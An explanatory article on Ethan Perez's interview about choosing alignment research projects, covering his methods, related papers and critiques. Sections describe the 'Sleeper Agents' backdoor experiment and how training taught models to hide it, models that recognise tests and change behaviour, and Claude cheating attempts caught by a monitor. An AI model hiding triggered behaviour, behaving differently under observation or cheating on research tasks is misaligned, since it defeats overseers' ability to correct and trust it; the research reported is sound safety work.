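# "How I Select Alignment Research Projects": Ethan Perez's Method for Choosing Research

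## Where do Ethan Perez's research projects come from?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains how he decides which alignment projects to work on. Perez posted the text, a lightly edited transcript of a video interview, on the forum LessWrong on 10 April 2024. It also appears on the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical discussion.

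Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni interviewed Perez. Sleight was working with him as an Astra fellow. The fellowship brought about twenty people to Berkeley in the first months of 2024 to do safety research under experienced advisers. Balesni came from Apollo Research, where he tested whether AI models can plan to misbehave later. He was spending a month at Constellation, the research centre that ran the fellowship, looking for ideas for Apollo's next projects.

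According to *Ethan Perez*, a short profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Perez earned his doctorate at New York University with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, and joined Anthropic in 2022. At the time of the interview, his team worked on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave safely when people try to make it misbehave. The method he describes is his own, not a policy of Anthropic or any other institution. He later told readers who dislike his research to ignore his advice on choosing projects.

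### Two ways to start

Perez starts projects in two ways. In top-down selection, or back-chaining, he begins with a problem that matters and reasons back to a project that would help solve it. In bottom-up selection, or forward-chaining, he begins with a promising technique or result and later works out which problem it could help solve. He calls this "following my nose", though he usually has a rough idea, not yet thought through, of how the work connects to some larger purpose.

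Balesni asked when Perez considers a project's theory of change, the account of how its results would lead to the outcome he wants. Perez replied that for some projects he does this only while the work is going on, because a first test takes so little time. He often gets from an idea to a result within a day, sometimes within a couple of hours, and sometimes after sending a few messages to a model. If the direction then turns out not to matter, he has lost very little time.

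Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one hunch in ten proves important and that each takes half a day to test. Testing ten hunches then takes a working week and, on average, turns up one that matters. A newcomer who reads for a month before running anything, as Perez says he has seen many junior researchers do, spends about four times as long and still has no result. This comparison depends entirely on tests taking only half a day. It also counts only the time lost on unimportant directions, and leaves out important problems that never come up because they can't be tested that quickly. Someone who chose every project this way would drift towards questions that can be tested on a model in an afternoon.

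Perez's second reason for testing early is that he finds some directions hard to discuss in the abstract. His example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or used for real. This matters because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, and its scores would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Perez thinks that whether a new evaluation of situational awareness is worth building depends largely on its details, so a researcher who asks a colleague before having any details will get a vague reply.

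Perez describes waking up with an idea for something to ask a model, wondering whether it would respond in an interesting way, and trying it in a playground, a web page for sending prompts directly to a model. The response looked interesting, which gave him what he calls a handle on the problem, a concrete result he could show to other people and extend. He had spent less than half a day reading about situational awareness and had never ranked it against other problems. He knew only that people in the field cared about it and that he seemed able to make progress.

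Sleight suspected that this works for Perez because he has good intuitions about alignment, in which case the advice might not carry over to other people. Perez agreed that the worry was fair but denied having especially strong intuitions. He said he knows roughly which areas others consider relevant and holds weaker opinions about them than most people do. Working at Anthropic also helps, because his colleagues are drawn to certain problems and he picks up their interests. So Perez's bottom-up projects rest on a list of worthwhile problems that other people have compiled, largely by top-down reasoning. A researcher without that list or such colleagues would have to guess which problems matter as well as which projects to try. Perez similarly says that pure bottom-up work will probably serve a junior researcher less well, unless a mentor supplies a direction or checks that it is well motivated.

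Perez trusts the borrowed list, however, because he thinks many areas of alignment research lack experiments more than they lack discussion. People have talked about a topic for a long time, but nobody has turned the talk into something a researcher can run. Someone who finds a workable experiment then adds something even without a new opinion about the topic's importance. This reasoning is weaker when the research direction is new, as with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. Perez says the first person to try steering should have thought a little harder about which problem it addressed. He would still have accepted a loose analogy as grounds for a derisking experiment, a quick, small test of whether an idea deserves a full project. The analogy was that steering guides a model's behaviour, as does reinforcement learning from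 human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards answers that people prefer.

### Learning from language feedback

Perez argues that bottom-up work is most productive in areas few people have explored. Around the time of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, hardly any alignment researchers worked on language models, and those who did could learn something from almost any sensible experiment. He expects similar but smaller opportunities whenever a clearly more capable generation of models arrives, such as GPT-4, or models gain a new ability, such as taking images as input or running code. He encourages all his collaborators to play with new abilities as soon as they appear.

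Perez's own example from the early period is a project on language feedback. RLHF usually learns from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs without explaining why. A written comment can include the reason. Perez spent a day or two testing whether language models could use such comments in the prompt. They seemed able to, and that result motivated a training algorithm.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, described the algorithm; Perez was one of the authors. It has three steps:

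1. A language model receives a text, a first summary of it and a person's written feedback on that summary, and produces 20 revised summaries.
2. A second program converts the feedback and each revision into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the revision closest to the feedback.
3. The researchers finetune a model on the selected revisions, which means that they train it further to produce summaries like them.

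Before trying this on real texts, the team tested the central assumption with an artificial task. They asked models of four sizes to remove up to three specific offensive words from sentences containing up to ten. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest did so 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%. A researcher who ran the same quick test on a smaller model would probably have dropped the idea, which supports Perez's point about retrying ideas when more capable models arrive.

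The main experiment used Reddit posts. The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries, trained GPT-3 on the resulting revisions, and tested it on 100 new posts. Human judges preferred its summaries to those written by the posts' authors 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A model trained on the unrevised summaries was preferred 44% of the time. With samples this small, the gap is suggestive at best, and the team said it planned larger evaluations to confirm the findings.

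In a larger evaluation, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to write feedback on 5,000 summaries, and spent about $40,000 on collecting the data and on human judgements. After training on all 5,000, their model beat human summaries 31.3% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 51%, because annotators had now written the human summaries too, and judges preferred these to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. Training on the human summaries themselves did slightly worse, at 28.9%. The researchers got their best result by having the feedback-trained model write 64 summaries of each post and using a second model, trained on comparisons, to pick one. The chosen summaries won 50.8% of the time, about level with the human ones.

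Two parts of the 2022 result did not carry over. Selecting the revision closest to the feedback now worked no better than selecting at random, so the team instead asked a language model whether each revision had incorporated the feedback. And 100 pieces of feedback were no longer enough to beat the model that wrote the first summaries, as they had been in 2022. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the feedback did. In the first study, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the improved summary should contain, while the hired annotators in the later study wrote more varied comments. The day or two of tests had correctly indicated that large models can use written feedback, but Perez could not have learned from them which version of the algorithm would work with other people's comments. Finding that out took another year.

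*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from summaries to short Python programming problems. The method raised the share that a model solved at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. Feedback written by a language model helped far less than feedback written by people. Scheurer and colleagues name Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of training an assistant on a model's criticism of its own answers, as later work that used their approach. If they are right, a project that began with a couple of days of curiosity contributed to the training of commercial systems, though Perez himself claims only that it extended RLHF to an important kind of feedback.

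### When the problem has to come first

Perez lists several circumstances that push him the other way, including a crowded field. He says that at first he would read for a month before choosing a project, then largely stopped because he decided that most of the literature had little to do with alignment. He now thinks that how much to read depends on the topic. He found a great deal of relevant research on adversarial robustness, for example. He would tell a collaborator who wanted to work on attacks against image-recognition systems, a subject with a long history, to read more before experimenting. For an unfamiliar area, he suggests reading for a day or so to find out whether there is much relevant research.

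Perez also chooses projects by urgency. Some AI companies have adopted responsible scaling policies, which require certain safety measures to be in place before the company develops more capable models. Under such a policy, the order in which problems are solved matters, because an unsolved problem may hold up everything after it or, worse, cause harm if the company goes ahead anyway. In early 2024, Perez expected that people would soon be able to do serious damage by "jailbreaking" models (getting around their safeguards), and he gave this as a main reason for working on robustness.

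The two modes also combined in Perez's work on robustness. His team chose the topic top-down and then had to choose a technique. They could train the model itself to resist attacks, add a separate monitor to watch it in use, or look for signs of an attack in its internal activity. They could not decide from first principles, so they tried things, pursued what seemed to work and kept thinking in parallel. Sometimes the results gave them clear reasons to switch techniques. Balesni suggested calling such projects top-down, since the topic comes first and only the method is open. Perez replied that the situational-awareness project did not fit, because he had never ranked that topic first on any list. When asked what share of his work over the previous six months fell into each mode, he could not say. A single project often switches between the modes, so the labels describe steps within a project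 better than whole projects.

Experiments help least when the uncertainty is conceptual, such as when a team does not know what would count as an interesting demonstration. Perez gives two examples of research areas with this problem. AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Research on model organisms of misalignment studies models that researchers have deliberately given a harmful trait. Before anyone builds anything in these areas, someone has to decide what the field or a policymaker would learn from the result.

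### "Sleeper Agents"

Evan Hubinger, Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others set out a research programme in August 2023 in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post that reads as a clear example of back-chaining. It starts from the near absence of strong empirical evidence about AI systems that deceive the people training them, the failure that worried the authors most. It then breaks stories of an AI takeover into components, including a misaligned goal, deception and situational awareness, and proposes to demonstrate each separately before combining them. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, compares the approach to infecting mice with a disease to look for treatments that might also work in people, though he grants in the same podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), that results in mice often fail to transfer.

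The post also explains why such a demonstration would be informative whatever the result. Suppose researchers build many models that behave well in training but pursue some other goal in use. If ordinary safety training removed the bad behaviour from all of them, that would be evidence against the danger. If it failed, researchers would have a concrete case on which to test better methods. According to the post, a new demonstration can take only a day with the right idea. Finding that idea was the hard part, and Perez says that Hubinger at some point took a week just to think about which model organisms the team should build. That week helped lead to "Sleeper Agents", which appeared on 12 January 2024 with Hubinger as lead author and Perez among the main contributors.

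The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt indicated 2024. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue is called a backdoor. They also trained some versions of the model on written examples of reasoning about how to get through training to pursue a goal later. The team used these versions to represent a model that pretends to be aligned for its own purposes, and the others to represent a model that an attacker has tampered with.

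Next the team applied safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the written reasoning from the training process. Then they changed the year to 2024 and examined the code. Hubinger recalls that roughly half the people he told about the experiment thought training in one setting obviously could not affect the other, while the rest thought RLHF would obviously generalise across both. He said on AXRP that neither side was right. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, and deceptive reasoning made it even easier to remove. The backdoor persisted in the largest models, where the reasoning made it more persistent. A later review, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), says the behaviour could survive supervised finetuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and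 train the model against them. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their cue more accurately and so hide the behaviour better.

Because the researchers put the backdoor there on purpose, the experiment provides little evidence about how often deception would arise by itself. Hubinger is explicit that the team was asking what would follow if it did. The 2023 post had already raised the harder objection that a trait researchers install may work differently inside a model from one that develops unprompted, so a remedy for the first may fail on the second. Hubinger's reply for the reasoning versions is that the models seemed to act on their deceptive reasoning rather than merely recite it, which would make them reasonably similar to the real danger. But he also thinks they probably reasoned this way because they were following an instruction to do so. The models therefore resemble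 the real danger in how a deceptive model might keep its behaviour through training, but much less in how it would become deceptive.

Work on that second question followed quickly. In June 2024 Hubinger, Perez and others published "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", which investigated the circumstances in which bad behaviour emerges. Other researchers at Anthropic used the original models for tests. In April 2024, less than two weeks after the interview appeared, Perez shared a follow-up titled "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents". A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* was still reporting tests of lie-detection methods on deliberately dishonest models.

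## How does Perez decide which ideas to pursue and which to drop?

However a project starts, Perez spends little time on it before asking others whether it is worth doing. The steps, which he mentions at different points in the interview, are, in order, a short, critical look at earlier work, about a day of experiments, a two-page document, comments from people whose judgement he trusts, and a decision on whether to pursue the project.

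### From first test to proposal

Perez reads papers to find out whether anyone has worked on the same problem, rather than one that only sounds similar. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a guide from February 2024, he says that researchers usually learn less from reading a paper than from running an experiment. He advises usually stopping after the title, abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper, but recommends reading a paper on exactly the same topic from start to finish.

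The guide also ranks quick experiments from least to most demanding. Researchers should begin by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window and rewriting the prompt to fix the mistakes they see. If that isn't enough, they can add a few ideal examples to the prompt, and then as many examples as will fit. The next steps are best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and a second model picks the best, and then finetuning. Reinforcement learning is a last resort because it needs more computing power and more complicated code. Perez estimates that careful ordering can yield at least ten times as much information per hour.

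*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) calls this stage "de-risk mode". John Hughes, an independent researcher who works with Perez, wrote most of the post. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode, usually in a notebook, a file where he can run short pieces of code and see the results immediately. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on very long prompts, in a notebook of about 50 lines. Thorough code reviews and documentation would only slow such a test down. If the idea works and needs several people or a lot of computing power, the team switches to "extended project mode" and rewrites the code properly, because a single bug could then force them to repeat days or weeks of experiments.

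After the first day or so of experiments, Perez writes up what he found and why he thinks it matters. A project proposal is about two pages long and covers the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends the document to people inside and outside Anthropic, including some whose views on AI safety he respects and others who know how hard the experiments would be.

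Reviewers mainly check whether the project would matter much if it succeeded completely and whether it would be hard to carry out. Perez finds objections about importance more useful at this stage. He says the staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, are very good at raising such objections, and that he has learned a lot from sharing his drafts with them.

Perez gives no formula, but a simple one shows why he needs reviewers as well as experiments. A project's expected value per unit of time is *p* × *v* / *t*, where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *v* is the value of success and *t* is the time it takes. A day of experiments improves the estimates of *p* and *t* but barely improves the estimate of *v*. If *v* is close to zero, the project isn't worth doing however quickly it goes. Reviewers can only guess at *v*, and people who share assumptions may all guess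 wrong. Perez decides from their specific comments and their general reaction, and offers no rule for cases where they disagree.

### Warning signs

Perez is wary of projects where the experiment loop, the time from starting one experiment to being able to start the next, takes more than a day, because he can then no longer run an experiment overnight and act on the result in the morning. A loop of more than a week is worse. He is also wary of projects that need a month of work before the first experiment can run. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he sets the limit for frequent experiments at about 16 hours, which leaves eight hours to study the results and prepare the next run.

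Over twelve working weeks, a team with a daily loop gets 60 results, while a team with a weekly loop gets 12, or about eight if it first spends a month on preparation. Since each result should inform the next experiment, the slower team has far fewer chances to correct a mistaken idea.

When Perez sees these warning signs, he first looks for a simpler experiment that would teach him nearly as much. The guide suggests using a smaller model, cutting a test set to 1,000 examples or even 300, and trying best-of-N sampling before reinforcement learning. These shortcuts can give misleading results, as a small model would have in the language-feedback project.

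Perez allows an exception for an idea so good that someone should do the setup work anyway. His example is RLHF, which he guesses took OpenAI's alignment team many months of full-time work to get running. Anyone who had treated his warning signs as strict rules would have rejected it. But he doesn't explain how to recognise such an idea in advance, and RLHF is easy to judge in hindsight.

The upfront work a project requires also changes with the available tools. Perez recalls that finetuning was harder until OpenAI offered a service that reduced it to a single line of code. In early 2024 he still wanted a reliable, efficient public implementation of RLHF, but knew of none that clearly met the need.

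### Other teams and other projects

Balesni asked what to do when another organisation is planning similar work. Perez recommends a 30-minute conversation to learn what the other team is trying to do. He finds the two problems almost always differ enough for both teams to carry on. If the problems are identical and the other team has already made progress, he would join that team or move to another area. If both teams are just starting, he would consider whether their skills fit and whether they would enjoy working together. If they can't collaborate, he thinks one group should take the project, and he is often glad to leave a good idea to someone else.

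In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, however, Perez says researchers benefit even when someone else publishes their idea first. They can build on the published work and compare it with their own, and agreement between the two makes both more credible. If independent results are that useful, it will sometimes be worth having two teams work on the same problem. His preference for a single team makes most sense when a field has many more open problems than researchers, as he thought alignment did in early 2024. He expected genuine overlap to become more common if the field grew.

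Perez can also drop a project because its researchers have something better to work on. He describes a common trap in which a project keeps making some progress but never produces a clear result. Its researchers ask whether continuing would be useful, and the answer is nearly always yes. Perez instead keeps specific alternatives in mind and asks whether the current project is better than the best of them. He also finds it emotionally easier to leave for something more exciting than to admit that a project isn't working.

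This comparison tends to favour new ideas because their difficulties haven't appeared yet. To reduce that bias, Perez advises junior researchers to explicitly pause the current project, spend a week derisking the alternative and then decide.

### Why a beginner should run one project

Perez has often compared projects by working on two at once, but he advises most junior researchers against it. Each project requires a fixed amount of time every week for attending meetings, reading papers and keeping track of the code. Beginners need more time for this because they know less of the field. Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, while one who spends 30 hours gets about 10 productive hours.

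On those figures, a beginner working 40 hours a week has 20 productive hours with one project, but none if they split the week equally between two. More generally, someone who works *H* hours a week on *n* projects, each with a fixed weekly overhead of *F* hours, has *H* − *nF* productive hours. If an experienced researcher's overhead were only five hours per project (an invented figure), a second project would reduce their productive time in a 40-hour week from 35 hours to 30. Losing those five hours may be reasonable in order to have an alternative at hand.

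Perez's figures are rough impressions, and he thinks the benefits grow faster than the hours. At 60 hours or more, he says, a researcher has the whole codebase in mind, can build on earlier experiments and gets more ideas from colleagues. So 20 productive hours would be a minimum for one project at 40 hours. But in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he warns that many researchers burn out, and says he built up his own hours over months or years. Beginners can still learn about alternatives with little effort, by talking to people about other directions and writing a two-page version of any that seem promising.

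### Two changes of direction

As an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Perez worked with Geoffrey Irving on collecting hard questions that people didn't know the answers to. They wanted to use the questions to test methods of scalable oversight, which aim to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Perez searched published collections of Google queries, found mostly dull factual questions, and began planning increasingly complicated ways to filter them. A colleague said this sounded difficult and asked whether he had tried generating questions with a language model. She sent him some generated questions right after the meeting, he thought they were excellent, and the project changed direction that week. She was probably Angeliki Lazaridou, whom the team later thanked for encouraging them to explore question generation.

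The team soon saw that generated questions could also reveal a model's faults. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described a test with three steps:

1. A language model writes questions.
2. The chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, identifies the offensive answers.

Both the question-writer and the chatbot used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The question-writer produced 500,000 different questions from a prompt that was just the start of a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

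The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer to provoke offensive replies. The most aggressive version did so more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The simpler method found fewer failures per question but a wider range of them.

In reply to the original 500,000 questions, the chatbot also repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data 1,709 times. In another test, Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. The chatbot gave some real helpline numbers in the wrong context, for instance as its own number. Adapting the prompt to a new kind of test typically took a few minutes. The team warned that the classifier could miss harmful replies or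 flag harmless ones, and recommended using the method alongside human testing.

At Anthropic, Perez later wanted to test whether models would say they seek power or have other undesirable traits. He wrote some test questions and sent them to Surge, a data-labelling company, whose workers wrote many more. Each round took about a week, and the workers found the task harder than expected. Perez was spending about 20% of his time on this alongside another project. One Friday he told his collaborators he would get models to write the evaluations that weekend. By the end of the weekend he had many that worked, and they looked so much more promising than his other project that he dropped it to pursue them.

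The resulting paper, "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations", appeared in December 2022. Anthropic reports that the researchers used more than 150 model-written evaluations and found previously unknown behaviours. The project's feedback loop had taken about a week, which Perez considers a warning sign, and he saved the project by finding a faster method.

Perez kept his original question at Anthropic and changed only how he answered it. The new technique at DeepMind led him from supervising answers that people can't check to a different problem, finding harmful replies, which became the subject of the published work. The quick results showed that generating questions worked, but not which problem was more important. Perez turned to human writers at Anthropic even though he had already seen at DeepMind how well models could write questions. He admits that he could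 have found both solutions sooner. Now, when he sees people doing a task by hand, his instinct is to ask them to try a language model first.

### Model-run testing in 2025 and 2026

Having models test other models is now routine. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test and a "judge" model scores the results. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations per tested model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

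Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for measuring how often a model behaves in one particular way. Researchers describe the behaviour, and models then invent scenarios, act them out and score the outcome. The team needed only a few days to create tests for four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models. Their best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, although the team had refined its instructions partly by studying the judge's mistakes. They also instructed models to display ten odd traits, and the tests distinguished nine of these from normal behaviour. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the one told to do it.

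People still check some of this work. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), researchers generated scenarios with both tools but reviewed each one before using it. To test the automated investigators themselves, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave 56 models hidden behaviours and measured how well an AI agent could find them. The agent did better when a model had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents than from demonstrations.

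Writing enough questions slowed Perez down, but it is no longer the main difficulty. Many capable models now recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, so a model may take fewer bad actions only because it overlooked its chance. Anthropic has since released Dish, an add-on that runs Petri's tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use.

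AI systems can also run the whole cycle of research. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude search the literature, propose ways to correct misbehaviour, train models and test them. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, or about one every 70 minutes. Its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Across the wider study, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic also notes that some kinds of misbehaviour may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. The cycle of experiments can now be much shorter than Perez's one-day limit, but faster experiments don't determine which problems are worth working on.

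### Conflicting advice to juniors

Perez's advice to junior researchers seems to conflict. He has doubts about purely bottom-up work without a mentor, but when Sleight asks for one lesson to take away, he says that bottom-up research is underrated. He says juniors who read for too long find a strong criticism of every idea and lose their motivation. He would prefer them to start a finetuning run that takes an hour and improve the direction as they go, partly by talking to other people.

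Much of the conflict disappears if someone else chooses the general problem. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez tells juniors to take their direction from a more senior colleague and explore methods within it. When he describes what he looks for in collaborators, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving a project's direction. For beginners he puts even more weight on getting ideas to work, because he often sets the direction himself. So his advice that juniors experiment sooner is mainly for people who already have someone to tell them whether the problem matters.

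A junior researcher without a mentor could use a two-page proposal to get guidance like a mentor's, but only if knowledgeable people agree to read it. Otherwise, their only source of criticism may be some of the reading Perez discourages. Perez does tell listeners to consider whether his advice applies to them, though.

Perez also supports junior researchers joining an experienced researcher's project even when they are unsure about its direction. He has seen people learn a lot from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher with strong and controversial opinions. Some of Perez's own collaborators came to disagree with his way of doing research and left to work on directions that interested them more.

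## Does this way of choosing lead to work that matters?

Perez's interview drew little attention at first. On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, it has 36 points and four comments, while *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which he had posted six weeks earlier, has 181 points. But other writers kept recommending the interview, linking to it in a post of advice on machine-learning safety research in July 2024, a reading list on evaluations that October, a guide to doing a PhD in AI safety in January 2025 and a reading list for generalists on 29 June 2026. The points and links show that some readers found the advice worth passing on, but not that it works, and one of the four comments argued that it doesn't.

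### The objection and Perez's reply

The commenter wrote that they would not point to Perez as an example of someone who chooses good projects. They summed up his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected this to yield a steady supply of publications with almost no counterfactual impact, meaning that little would have been different without them. They thought someone else would probably have done something similar, and that the results were unlikely to change what people think or build.

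This summary leaves out Perez's top-down projects and the reviewers who read his proposals. It describes his bottom-up work fairly accurately, since he began testing situational awareness because people cared about it and he seemed able to make progress. The objection also combines the claim that other people would have done the work anyway with the claim that the work achieves little whoever does it, and the two need separate answers.

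A simple model shows how much the first claim matters. Suppose a result brings a benefit *b* for every year it is available, up to a point *T* years from now. Another team would produce the same result with probability *q*, but *d* years later. The expected counterfactual impact is then:

*b* × [*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *T*]

If, to use invented numbers, *T* is five years, *q* is 80% and *d* is six months, the project is worth 1.4 years of benefit instead of five. It would still be worth half a year if another team were certain to follow. So duplication removes most of a project's value only when another team is both likely to follow and close behind. But if *b* is near zero, the project is worth little whatever the other values are, so the commenter's second claim is more damaging.

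Perez answered on 12 April 2024 with caveats that he said he should have included in the interview. He told people who dislike his research to ignore his advice, and acknowledged that forward-chaining is controversial on the Alignment Forum, though less so among machine-learning researchers. He likes it partly because he thinks some existing research agendas are at least somewhat promising and have too few people working on them. A team that works quickly and well, he said, could double the amount of good work on one of these agendas. He said forward-chaining is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get too much work. He also said that he values back-chaining and had used it for "Sleeper Agents".

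Perez guessed that he and the commenter disagreed about whether alignment research mainly lacks good ideas (idea-bottlenecked) or people to carry out the ideas it has (execution-bottlenecked). Doubling the work on an agenda is valuable only if the agenda was already valuable, so his reply depends on that assumption. He offered no argument that would persuade someone who rejected it.

### Dividing the credit

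Perez recommended a blog post by Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, to help decide between ideas and execution. Dettmers asks how to divide the credit for an idea's impact, which he distinguishes from the credit for having the idea first. In one thought experiment, someone has every idea in deep learning but can't communicate any of them, and so has no effect on the world. In another, other people learn the ideas but nobody can turn them into working code, and most people soon lose interest. Dettmers concludes that ideas, communication and implementation each deserve a third of the credit.

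He assumes that everyone in a group contributes equally, so he divides each third equally among its members. If one person has all the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the originator gets 1/3 and everyone else gets 1/3000. If there are instead 1,000 originators and one implementer, the implementer gets 1/3. The model therefore gives the most credit per person to the role with the fewest people, which is presumably why Perez finds it useful.

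But Dettmers's shares are averages, and someone choosing a project needs to know what one more person would add. Let *V*(*n*) be the total value produced when *n* people implement an idea. Dettmers's method credits each implementer with *V*(*n*)/(3*n*), while a newcomer adds *V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*). If 1,000 people have written the same program, the next person to write it adds nothing but still receives 1/3003 of the credit. If the 1,000 have instead each solved a different, equally valuable problem and more such problems remain, the newcomer adds 1/1000 of the existing value, about three times their share of the credit. The originator's share also stays at 1/3 whether somebody else would have had the idea a week later or never.

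In another of Dettmers's examples, one person has all the ideas but can explain them to only one other, who can pass them on to only one more, who explains them to the world. Dettmers uses PageRank, a method of ranking the members of a network by their connections, and gives the three about 34%, 43% and 23% of the credit. But the ideas wouldn't reach the world if any one of the three were missing, so each person's counterfactual impact is the whole value. These impacts add up to 300%, whereas shares of credit have to add up to 100%. Dettmers's model may be a fair way to thank people afterwards, but a researcher can't use it to work out whether alignment already has enough implementers.

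### Looking where the light is

Eight months after the interview, John Wentworth (2024) explained more fully, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, how a whole field could end up working on easy projects. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

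Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something, even though nobody can easily measure whether it makes humanity safer. As this repeats, most of the field ends up working on problems like Bob's. Wentworth adds that people who glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin tend to turn back to something easier and justify it afterwards.

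Perez's rules would apply the same pressure much faster. He distrusts projects that take a month to produce a first result, and he leaves a project when another looks more promising. A researcher who followed these rules strictly would abandon Alice's problem within weeks. (Perez has also worked on Bob's problem; he posted a study of debate two months before the interview.) The main protection in his method is the two-page proposal, which lets reviewers object that the project wouldn't matter even if it succeeded, but this protection is weak if the reviewers have come through the same selection.

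Wentworth's argument has limits too. He assumes that most alignment researchers are streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the case against particular projects. He also grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reader who later reviewed the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers can do great work by following their curiosity if their judgement is developed enough. Perez's position is similar, and he has doubts about beginners who work bottom-up without a mentor.

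Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work regardless. He also compared Wentworth's complaint with earlier criticism of neural networks. Some language researchers had long insisted that these systems imitated the surface of language and made no progress towards understanding, and many academics paid little attention to GPT-2, but this seemingly shallow work turned out to be on the path to far more capable systems. Wentworth answered that the amount of poor work worried him less than the fact that it was the most popular. He accepted that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, might plausibly reach the central problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected.

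Gao's comparison shows that critics can mistake the beginning of a solution for a distraction. But it gives no way to recognise such a beginning at the time, and plenty of shallow-looking work leads nowhere. Wentworth's argument applies more directly to Perez, who sometimes picks a subject because other people care about it. If researchers crowd into topics because those topics yield results, a topic's popularity is poor evidence of its importance.

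Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, is much more optimistic about work with quick feedback. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2025 as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that AI safety used to consist largely of theorising and trying to persuade people to care, but now offers many well-defined projects. He listed 39, including training deceptive models to study them and building classifiers to block jailbreaks, both of which are close to Perez's own work. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, and he said that he isn't a neutral party.

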